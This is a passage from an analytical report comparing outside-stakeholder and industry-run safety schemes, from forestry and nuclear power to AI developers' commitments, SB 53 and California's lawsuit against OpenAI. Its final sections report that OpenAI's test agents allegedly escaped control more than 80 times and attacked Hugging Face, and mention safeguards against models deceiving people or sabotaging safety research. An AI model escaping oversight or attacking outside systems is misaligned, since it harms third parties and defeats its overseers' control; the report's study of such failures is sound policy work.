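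This copying hides part of what the multi-stakeholder schemes achieved, and may make industry look better at regulating itself than it is. Abbott and Snidal's fear that companies will shop around for lenient rules still applies, and Donaghey and Reinecke expect weaker schemes to improve only where they face a strong rival and outsiders keep up the pressure. A developer-only AI framework with no stricter competitor might be worse than either CERTFOR or the Alliance.

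| Pair | Who votes | Who checks | Sanctions | Result | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSC and CERTFOR in Chile | FSC: environmental, social and economic chambers. CERTFOR: led by industry, without civil society in the drafting | Third parties in both | Loss of the label | FSC reduced forest conversion more | FSC's early members had cleared less and wanted a green reputation; FSC also penalised past clearing |
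| Accord and Alliance | Accord: brands and unions. Alliance: mainly brands and experts | Specialist inspectors using common standards | Loss of orders in both; arbitration against brands in the Accord | Accord gave complainants stronger protection; Alliance paid displaced workers faster; no demonstrated difference in building safety | The Accord's contract; different brands; many shared factories |
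| GNI and Industry Dialogue | GNI: companies and outside groups. Dialogue: companies | GNI: independent assessors and its board. Dialogue: mainly the companies themselves | Mostly damage to reputation | No measured difference in users' protection | Internet and telecoms companies face different government powers; secrecy hides outcomes |

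## Case histories: multi-stakeholder schemes that failed and an industry that policed itself

MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) is the harshest assessment of schemes that give outsiders a vote. It covers 40 multi-stakeholder initiatives, standing bodies that companies and outside groups run jointly, and concludes that they failed to protect human rights. American nuclear utilities have policed one another since 1979 with hardly any outsiders in charge, and their government regulator praises the results. The details of these cases don't support the conclusion that outsiders add nothing, though the overall results might suggest it.

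### Forty initiatives

MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that began as a project at Harvard Law School, studied 40 international bodies that have a board drawn from several groups, set standards that affect human rights, and have some means of checking that members comply. They include the Forest Stewardship Council, the Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative, and together have more than 10,000 member companies. Over ten years, the researchers read more than 1,500 pages of rules and policies, interviewed hundreds of people and observed meetings. They also invited each body to review the data about itself.

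| Feature | How many initiatives had it |
|---|---|
| Both companies and civil society on the main decision-making body | 98 per cent of those that disclose its membership |
| Affected people on that body | 13 per cent, and never as a majority |
| A requirement for unannounced audits | A minority |
| Monitoring reports published online | Half of those reviewed that monitor compliance |
| A public list of suspended or expelled members | 11 of the 18 with power to discipline members |
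| A complaints procedure | 27 of 40 |
| Published outcomes of complaints | 7 of those 27 |
| Formal help for people who complain | 6 |
| Direct measurement of their effect on affected people in the past five years | 5 of the 20 oldest |

Civil society groups sat on nearly every board, so a lack of seats doesn't explain the weak results further down the table. MSI Integrity puts more weight on how the boards make decisions. Reformers usually need a majority or a consensus, so they have to win over companies that would bear the cost of the reform. Opponents can also delay a proposal while a small charity uses up its money and staff time. Campaigners with a veto can protect a good rule, but they still need other members' votes to strengthen a bad one, and MSI Integrity found many of the rules weak from the start.

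Professional auditors did most of the checking. MSI Integrity examined the procedures of the ten oldest and ten newest initiatives and found that none addressed all the obstacles a worker might face in speaking to an auditor, such as the risk of reprisals or the lack of an independent interpreter. When an audit revealed a serious breach, the member could dispute it, and the board or certifier might then delay a decision. In the worst cases, members resigned instead of correcting the breach.

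The way the schemes describe themselves may also mislead people. More than three-quarters use words like "sustainable", "fair" or "responsible" in their name or mission, but only one of eight prominent supply-chain schemes required employers to pay a living wage by a fixed date.

MSI Integrity concluded that governments shouldn't rely on multi-stakeholder schemes to detect abuse, hold companies to account or compensate victims. It still thought them useful for sharing knowledge, building trust and trying out ideas. It also accepted that they can improve conduct when a company sincerely wants to change, but found that they can do little once that goodwill runs out. In AI, such a scheme might teach developers better ways to test their models, but membership alone would be poor evidence that a developer's models are safe.

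### Objections to the review

Bennett Freeman, who helped to found or govern four of the initiatives, replied in a blog series from Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic that it was too early to dismiss them. He argued that the founders wanted to supplement governments, not replace them, and gave each scheme a limited task. The Global Network Initiative, for example, was never meant to address every threat to free speech online. He added that it is hard to show which abuses a scheme has prevented.

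Freeman isn't a neutral judge, since he co-founded the Global Network Initiative and was its board secretary for ten years. But even he thought the absence of trade unions from the Fair Labor Association's board had damaged its credibility, and that a similar scheme for security at oil and mining sites had been too secretive. Both he and MSI Integrity want laws as well as voluntary schemes. They differ mainly over whether a weak scheme is a foundation to build on or mostly gives undeserved reassurance.

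A more serious problem is that MSI Integrity did not compare multi-stakeholder initiatives with similar industry-run schemes. Its figures show that many multi-stakeholder initiatives lack basic protections, but not whether schemes without outsiders do better or worse. The list of 40 includes PEFC, the forestry industry's own label, but not the Bangladesh Accord, which gave unions enforceable rights. An average across such a list is a poor guide to what outsiders with real power can achieve. Another contributor to the series similarly questioned, in the International Human Rights Clinic's *MSIs and the Search to Cure the Global Governance Gap*, whether it made sense to group schemes with such different aims.

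Much of the evidence also concerns written procedures, but a scheme may prevent abuse despite a poor complaints procedure, or ignore an excellent one. If only a quarter of the oldest initiatives have recently measured their effect on the people they are supposed to help, few benefits have been proven partly because few studies have been done. That doesn't excuse the initiatives, many of which claim broad success without publishing any evidence.

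### The certificate at Ali Enterprises

In 1997, one of the 40 bodies, Social Accountability International (SAI), created SA8000, a standard for decent working conditions. SAI set the rules but didn't inspect factories. A related organisation, Social Accountability Accreditation Services (SAAS), accredited private companies, including Italy's RINA, to issue certificates. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time Line of the Ali Enterprises Case*, RINA subcontracted its inspection of the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, to another firm, RI&CA. SAAS had not accredited RI&CA, which approved an unusually high share of the factories it inspected in Pakistan.

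RI&CA audited the factory in June and July 2012. RINA, which never visited the factory itself, issued the certificate on 20 August. On 11 September a fire killed more than 250 people there. The factory had no fire alarms, and both exits on the second floor were permanently locked. An illegally built wooden mezzanine burned quickly and blocked the stairs, while grilles on the windows stopped people from climbing out.

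Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, fought for compensation for the families, so its account isn't neutral, although it takes its description of the building's faults from an official report. RINA maintained that the factory had met the standard at the time of the audit, and that photographs showed conditions then were substantially different from those on the day of the fire. But managers may have changed conditions just for the audit. Survivors recalled that managers had threatened to dismiss them unless they lied to auditors, and one worker told Clean Clothes Campaign that fire extinguishers appeared only on audit days.

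Even if RINA's account is correct, a certificate less than a month old wasn't reliable evidence that workers could get out of the building. If the survivors are right, the managers staged what the inspectors saw. Inspectors can counter staging by arriving unannounced and speaking to workers somewhere they feel safe, which most of the 40 initiatives didn't require.

The length of the chain also mattered. To deny a dangerous factory its certificate, the inspectors had to see the danger, report it to RINA and have RINA act on the report. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works only about half the time:

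0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

The accreditor, SAAS, could have improved those odds by repeating some inspections, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. But according to Social Accountability International's *Q & A*, RINA informed SAAS of the certificate the day after the fire. If SAAS first learned of it then, it could not have questioned the certificate before the fire.

Besides failing to prevent harm, the certificate may have caused some. The factory's main customer was the German discount retailer KiK, which didn't dispute an estimate that it bought 90 per cent of the output. An account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* (2020) argues that certification left KiK and the owners with no incentive to make the building safer. A buyer that large could have insisted on unlocked exits, but the certificate gave it an excuse not to check them.

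After the fire, RINA complained that the government hadn't followed up its own inspections, while SAI and SAAS held RINA "solely responsible for decisions at that facility". When labour groups asked for the audit reports, the organisations cited confidentiality. KiK paid $1 million in emergency relief, and in 2016, after a long campaign and talks led by the International Labour Organization, it agreed to fund another $5.15 million. The first long-term payments reached families in May 2018. Clean Clothes Campaign found that SAI, SAAS and RINA had paid the families nothing.

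The scheme learned from the disaster. By December 2012 the board had banned subcontracting in Pakistan, and RINA reported that SAAS later strengthened the fire safety rules. This fits MSI Integrity's view that multi-stakeholder schemes are better at learning than at protecting people.

SA8000's outside participants could influence the standard, but a subcontractor inspected the factory with the locked doors and a commercial certifier approved it. An AI scheme could fail in the same way if civil society groups helped write its tests but never learned who ran them, which version of the model was tested, or how the developer had prepared for them.

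### Nuclear executives as inspectors

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), every company that operated a commercial nuclear plant in the country had belonged to it ever since. Its board consisted of 14 utility executives. An advisory council, drawn mainly from outside the nuclear industry, could advise but not vote.

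About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team of 15 to 20 people, including experienced reactor operators from other companies. They study maintenance and equipment, watch the control-room staff handle simulated emergencies, and assess whether managers put safety first. The team then lists what the plant needs to improve, the company commits to specific repairs or changes, and later teams check whether these worked.

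INPO also rates each plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and tells the company's chief executive the rating in private. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual conference where chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session. This adds to the pressure, because executives with low-ranked plants have to face peers who understand exactly what the ranking means.

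Nuclear companies also have a selfish reason to care about each other's safety. Three Mile Island damaged public confidence in all of them, including those with good records, and another accident might do worse. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on how the industry changed *Hostages of Each Other*. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but before 2005 Responsible Care had nothing like INPO's teams of inspectors.

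An uncooperative company might also have trouble getting insurance. Members of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, have authorised INPO to share their evaluation reports with the insurer, which checks them for anything that could affect whether it will insure those members. INPO can suspend a member that won't respond to its findings, which would make insurance harder to get, though by 2007 it had never needed to. In the notation used earlier, S, the penalty for being caught, was large even though the public never saw the ratings.

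Claims Journal (2010) attributed INPO's success to chief executives' involvement and harsh private reviews rather than federal authority, costly penalties or public embarrassment. That seems to understate the role of the law. A utility can't run a reactor without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and its executives knew this when they heard their ratings. If INPO finds a fault that federal rules require a company to report, it must make sure the NRC is told. NRC staff may also observe some of INPO's work.

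Outsiders have a vote in one part of the system, evidently because INPO's designers didn't trust the industry with every judgement. A separate accrediting board decides whether each plant's training programmes meet the industry's standards, and it can put a programme on probation or withdraw its accreditation. At most two of the board's five members may come from utilities, and the NRC nominates some of the candidates.

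### Better performance and a hidden hole

INPO's own figures show a large improvement. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had each fallen to about a seventh of their earlier level.

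It is harder to tell how much of this INPO caused. Every utility had joined, so researchers have no comparison group, and government rules, equipment and operators' experience were changing over the same years. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO executive Jeff Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own staff. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites MIT research from 1998 that linked INPO to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output, but that research used a model of the whole industry's performance rather than an experiment.

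Companies also profited from much of what INPO asked for. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. Peer inspection is easier when better safety also means more electricity to sell than when safety requires a plant to stop running.

The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio provided such a test. In 2002 its owner discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity about the size of a football most of the way through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. The corrosion had gone on for several years. On INPO's normal schedule, at least one of its teams would have visited the plant during that time.

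INPO's confidential report on the incident blamed managers for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002) recounts that the public learned this only because somebody leaked the report to the New York Times. INPO then required every plant to act on the lessons, and in 2003 it began inspections aimed at this type of corrosion. Its members may well have received a franker account than INPO would have written for the public. But outsiders could not know how candid INPO had been with the plant before the corrosion was discovered, or whether the plant's executives had listened.

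The regulator did no better. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rapid Regulator Response*, the NRC announced that Davis-Besse was among the country's top performers on the same day in April 2002 that it reported how badly corrosion had reduced the plant's safety margins. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. A second set of inspectors therefore adds less assurance if both sets rely on the same company's account or tend to miss the same problems.

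INPO's success may also be making the regulator less vigilant. Camacho reports that the NRC plans fewer inspections, which its chair, Ho Nieh, has partly justified by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Nieh called INPO's assessments "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Fewer government inspections would leave the public more dependent on INPO, whose plant reports aren't public.

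The common fate that held INPO together is looking weaker too. Of nine companies in a federal programme to test new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers by April 2026. Aalo Atomics, one of the others, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Newcomers haven't experienced the benefits of membership, and some may see it mainly as more bureaucracy. Insurers use INPO's practices when deciding whom to cover and at what price, so they could still push newcomers towards it.

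Other industries might find INPO difficult to copy. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission suggested a similar organization for oil companies. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* pointed out that American reactors were on only 66 sites, belonged to 26 utilities and used fairly similar technology. The oil industry had many more companies and sites, and its executives worried about revealing proprietary techniques. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* added that collective action by oil companies could raise antitrust concerns.

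AI has few leading developers, which would help a body like INPO work. But an INPO for AI would send engineers from one developer to inspect a competitor's most valuable secrets. An accident at one developer also wouldn't necessarily hurt the others. It might bring new laws for all of them, or it might send that developer's customers to a rival.

### Farmworkers with contracts

Florida farmworkers designed a scheme around the kind of knowledge the Karachi auditors lacked. The Coalition of Immokalee Workers created the Fair Food Program for the state's tomato fields. Large buyers sign binding contracts with the Coalition, agreeing to pay a small premium that goes to the pickers and to stop buying from any grower the programme suspends for breaking its code of conduct. Workers teach one another the code and can report breaches to a hotline run by a separate monitoring body, which also audits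 the farms.

The workers can report what they see every day, including after auditors leave, and growers lose sales if they don't correct a serious breach. The workers don't have to persuade a board on which growers can block them. The arrangement resembles the Bangladesh Accord, but here the workers' own organisation designed the scheme, and buyers are bound to it directly.

MSI Integrity presents worker-driven schemes of this type as an alternative to the 40 multi-stakeholder schemes it reviewed, because workers design them and can legally enforce the rules. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Be Wary of the Foxes* likewise treats them as examples of a real shift in power. These are advocates' judgements, and MSI Integrity wrote that the ability of any private scheme to protect rights needs further study. These schemes also depend on buyers large enough to matter to growers and a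 workforce that can recognise abuse.

### What separates the cases

Giving outsiders votes is not consistently associated with success. Auditors certified a lethally unsafe factory under SA8000, a standard from a multi-stakeholder body, while nuclear safety improved greatly under INPO, which had a board of executives, though INPO may not have caused the improvement. Votes are therefore not enough, but INPO doesn't show that outsiders are unnecessary. The most powerful outsider in nuclear safety was the government, which could close a plant whether or not its owner belonged to INPO. Most AI frameworks have no outsider with equivalent power.

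The incentives of the people closest to the inspection seem to matter more. An engineer who inspects another utility's reactor works in an industry that one bad accident could cripple, and a tomato picker suffers if a supervisor breaks the rules. The people who inspected and certified Ali Enterprises had far less to fear from missing a fault. Bad findings also carried a substantial cost, through insurance under INPO and through lost sales under the Fair Food Program. A factory could in principle lose its SA8000 certificate, but only if the same weak chain of inspectors found the problem.

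INPO's experience suggests that private findings can change a company's conduct when the people who receive them can punish the company or embarrass its chief executive. Publicity matters more for credibility, because without it outsiders have to take the results on trust. An AI scheme could keep sensitive details private while publishing the overall rating and whether the developer had fixed the faults, which would give customers and legislators information they could act on.

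These explanations come from a few cases that became famous because they went very badly or very well. The Ali Enterprises fire shows that a chain of certification can fail, but not how often it does. According to 3BL Media, SAI's investigation after the fire covered 17 certified facilities in Pakistan. To judge whether certification made factories safer, researchers would need to know how many certified and uncertified factories had locked exits, and whether the certified ones were already safer before they applied.

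INPO poses the opposite problem, because severe accidents are so rare. Suppose that, without INPO, American reactors would together have had an average of one severe accident since 1979. If such accidents happen independently, there would still be about a 37 per cent chance of having none. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that INPO prevented a disaster, even though it fits the executives' story. The reluctant reactor startups may eventually give researchers the comparison group they have lacked, though selection bias would complicate the comparison.

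## How well AI companies keep the commitments they wrote themselves

King and Lenox could test Responsible Care against a federal pollution register that covered both members and non-members. AI has no equivalent register, so researchers studying whether developers keep their safety commitments rely mostly on what developers publish about themselves. Some of these researchers score whether companies did what they promised, while others score how extensive the commitments are.

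### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the White House about the safety and security of their AI models. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protect the models from theft, reward people who report flaws, and publish what the models can and can't do. The White House let each company decide how to keep these promises and created no mechanism to monitor the results.

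In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on public evidence up to the end of 2024. They counted only companies' own disclosures and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero therefore means that they found no adequate evidence, and it does not show that the company broke its promise.

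For each company, the researchers read the main policy documents, technical reports and blog posts, then used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. Two of them scored the company independently, each giving a source and a quotation, and the whole team settled any disagreement. One promise was to include AI systems in existing bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Adobe got the point because it had extended its programme to Firefly, its image generator. Salesforce had also claimed credit for its programme, but it didn't get the point because it hadn't specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

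A companion indicator measured whether the company had established bounties, contests or prizes. Adobe failed it because it had only expanded an existing programme, so it scored 50 per cent for third-party reporting. This seems harsh, since a company that has opened its existing programme to AI has little need for another. The average for third-party reporting was 34.4 per cent, and eight companies scored zero. With only two indicators, that average implies that three companies scored 100 per cent and five scored 50. If meeting either indicator had earned full marks, the average would have been 50 per cent.

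The two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 scores. Companies received just over half the available points, so two people assigning points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. The phrase "protecting children", for example, gives a scorer little guidance. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

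### Who scored well

Companies scored an average of 53.3 per cent. (The paper's abstract gives 54, but 53.3 matches the averages for the separate groups.) OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3.

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0 per cent |
| Signed in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6 per cent |
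| Signed in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3 per cent |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4 per cent |
| Non-members | 10 | 40.7 per cent |

Frontier Model Forum members' lead over non-members is weak evidence for letting developers govern themselves, even though developers alone run the Forum. Its members include the best-known AI developers, and four of them founded it in the same month that they signed the commitments. Membership also earned points directly. Amazon got two of 30 possible points for sharing information through the Forum, which is 6.7 percentage points, or a fifth of the gap between members and non-members.

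Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored better because their business practices already fitted the commitments. If they are right, OpenAI and Anthropic would have done much of what earned their high scores without any commitment. The researchers would like companies to report what they changed after signing, which would come closer to measuring effectiveness than the scores do.

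The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers produced by training, which a thief could copy to run the model. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but with 11 companies on zero and none above 66.7, it can't exceed 20.8.) A zero may reflect caution, since companies have good reason to keep some security arrangements secret. But each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have revealed more without helping thieves.

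Some signatories also had few weights to protect because they mostly don't develop models. They apparently lost points for this, whereas companies gained points when a promise about watermarking didn't apply to them. Amazon, for example, got the point for watermarking audio because its model didn't produce audio. Cases like this helped raise the average for watermarking to 92.2 per cent. The overall average combines broken promises, unpublished work and duties that didn't apply to the company, so it is safer to treat it as a measure of disclosure than as a rate of compliance.

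### What the frameworks promise

The 16 companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 took on a more specific task. The core of the agreement was that each company would have a framework for managing severe risks. Nine of the 16 had also signed the White House commitments. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted 12 companies that had published a framework by December 2025. By that count, at least four of the original signatories had not, and more if any of the 12 was not an original signatory.

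Researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI assessed what the 12 frameworks commit each company to do. They used 65 criteria, some weighted more heavily than others, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scores well if, for example, it defines how much risk the company will accept, specifies safeguards in advance and identifies who can stop a release.

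Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the 12 on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Safeguards | 21 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Identifying risks | 16 per cent | 47 per cent |
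| Analysing risks | 17 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Overall | 18 per cent | 54 per cent |

The largest gap is in governance, where most companies haven't borrowed practices from other industries, even though doing so requires no new science. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Both criteria concern a company's own staff, so the frameworks are weak even on checks that don't involve outsiders. Stelling and colleagues conclude that independent oversight is largely absent.

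Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 80 per cent and Cohere 43, while Stelling and colleagues, in the SaferAI study, gave them 34 and 8. These results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had published evidence of doing what it told the White House it would do. Stelling and colleagues compared what each company's own framework promises with a demanding ideal. They did not assess whether the company keeps those promises, so following or ignoring its framework would not change its score.

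The ideal is open to dispute. It comes from an earlier paper whose lead author, Campos, also worked on this one, and it requires information that developers may not yet know how to provide, such as the probability of a given harm. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But the field's youth doesn't explain the gap between the median and the peer ceiling, since each practice in the ceiling has already been promised by at least one developer.

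They also object to wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which many frameworks use for decisions as serious as pausing development. Such phrases make it hard to predict what the company will do and hard to prove afterwards that it broke a commitment.

A third scorecard, the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, covers companies' safety practices beyond their frameworks. The edition that Stelling and colleagues describe has 33 indicators in six domains. It is harder for a company to score well on a broad index with one well-written document, but good marks in most areas can hide a serious weakness in another when they are combined into an overall grade.

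### Whether scoring changes anything

Stelling and colleagues argue that public assessments encourage companies to improve, and cite research suggesting that companies often respond when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Amodei similarly claims that job candidates make rival developers take an interest in safety practices. Scores may also work indirectly. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's study of an index that has rated telecoms and technology companies on users' rights since 2015. Kogen found that the index gave social movements information they could use in their campaigns.

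None of this shows that AI developers became safer after they were scored. Wang and colleagues assessed companies at only one point in time, and Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks when they revised them. Even a higher score wouldn't show that a company had become safer, because a company can raise its score by publishing more. If Salesforce's bounty programme already covers its AI systems, the company could gain a point by adding one sentence to a web page, which would inform customers without making the systems more secure.

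A better test would compare how companies changed after their first score with how similar, unscored companies changed over the same period. That is difficult when raters score all the leading developers. The next best test might be to keep some criteria unpublished and see whether companies improve on those too. If they improve only on the published criteria, they are probably writing to raise their scores.

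These studies also can't show what outsiders would add, because they cover only commitments that companies made to a government or wrote for themselves. They have no comparison group of developers whose rules civil society or independent experts had voted on. A median of 18 per cent leaves plenty of room for improvement, but outsiders might either secure better rules or accept vague ones to keep companies participating.

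### Rewriting the promise

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It argued that the world could be less safe if it paused alone.

A pause by Anthropic would reduce overall harm only if it prevented more harm at Anthropic than it added elsewhere. Suppose a pause would prevent 10 units of expected harm but send customers and researchers to less careful rivals. The pause would be worthwhile if that shift added 4 units of harm, but not if it added 15. Nobody can measure either quantity with much confidence, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the higher estimate of the harm added elsewhere.

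The change may still have made Anthropic's remaining commitments more believable. A pledge is worth little if outsiders doubt that the company would honour it, and dropping such a pledge is more honest than keeping it for show. But a pledge to pause is useful mainly because it binds the company when pausing would badly hurt its business. If the company can withdraw the pledge as that point approaches, it has committed to pausing only when doing so would do its business little harm.

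Dropping the commitment to pause could only help Anthropic's compliance score, because the company can no longer be marked down for breaking it. The change should lower a score for the framework's contents, since Stelling and colleagues regard such a commitment as part of a sound framework. Their figure of 34 per cent for Anthropic predates the revision.

Stelling and colleagues complain that companies often revise their frameworks without a change log or a justification, so outsiders can't easily distinguish a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic provided both, so critics could dispute its reasoning, but they couldn't delay the decision. Outsiders with a vote might have blocked the change or demanded something in return, but they might also have found the argument about rivals persuasive. The case illustrates that outsiders lack a vote, but it doesn't prove that they would have used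 one well.

Other companies besides Anthropic also tie their conduct to their competitors'. Several of the 12 frameworks measure risk relative to what other companies do, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let standards fall across all of them. Even under OpenAI's clause, which keeps the company more protective than the rival it is responding to, the least careful developer would influence how careful the others have to be.

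### When a company's own promise becomes law

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives some of these promises legal force. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the law took effect in January 2026 and requires major AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must address catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million, according to Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance*. The law also sets up a system for reporting safety incidents and protects whistleblowers.

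Under SB 53, companies write their own frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low minimum standard. A company can adopt any plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it. The law therefore deals much more with whether companies follow their plans and describe them honestly than with how strict the plans are. It may even discourage strict plans, because a company can now be fined for breaking any additional promises it makes.

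Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the strictest duties. If the company thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of paying the fine, its expected loss is $500,000, so the fine alone wouldn't deter a breach that brought in more than that. Several violations would cost more, and the company might lose even more revenue if customers left after an official finding that it had broken its own safety rules.

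The Midas Project tried to use the law within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first model it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and the judgement of its Safety Advisory Group indicated that the model lacked this autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on proxies.

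OpenAI had therefore written the clause, interpreted it, chosen the tests and judged the results. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, disputed OpenAI's interpretation and thought the clause was clear. The Midas Project argued that if the clause was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office wouldn't tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. An outside referee could apply the same principle to a safety framework, which would give developers a reason to write more clearly.

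SB 53 may not last in its present form. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes a challenge by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI to a different Californian law, which requires AI developers to summarise their training data. The company argues that this requirement violates its right to free speech. If the appeal court agrees and applies the strictest constitutional test, companies could use the ruling against SB 53 as well. Developers could still keep their frameworks, but California might not be able to make them publish anything.

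Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 before it passed, but the company now wants a stronger law. In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. One expert suggested to Fortune that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI may be motivated by both safety and competition, and the proposal would be useful even if competition were the stronger motive.

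### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents, using older and broader laws than SB 53. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, a harm or danger affecting a considerable number of people.

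Press accounts don't list SB 53 as a separate claim. One possible reason is that the law doesn't clearly require companies to monitor models during testing. In August, OpenAI asked California to add such a duty, which it probably wouldn't have done if the law already clearly imposed one.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in an environment with exploitable flaws and without proper oversight, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also accuses the company of missing or ignoring signs that its agents were escaping, while it assured the public that it was testing them under strict controls and constant oversight. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face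 Hack* (2026) reports that he calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. A company's public assurances can therefore expose it to a lawsuit even where no AI law covers them.

According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. OpenAI also had the highest score for keeping its White House commitments. That score may still be right, because it covered different promises and stopped at the end of 2024. But researchers who score only what a company publishes would have missed most of these incidents.

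OpenAI rejects the state's account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer had identified. The KQED interview *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) also reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling the investigation and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face. The 80 cases came from the company's own reports, and not all of them were attacks on outsiders. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

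The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but it could count violations differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter far more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other. OpenAI's own framework gives no outsider that power. But if the two sides settle before trial, much of the evidence may never become public.

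## AI rules written with civil society, academics and governments

California's SB 53 lets AI developers write their own safety frameworks and then requires them to follow those frameworks. The European Union instead had people outside the companies write its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, so any change in their conduct could come from the Act instead of the Code. The Code is still the best case in AI for studying what happens when outsiders draft the rules.

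### Who wrote the Code

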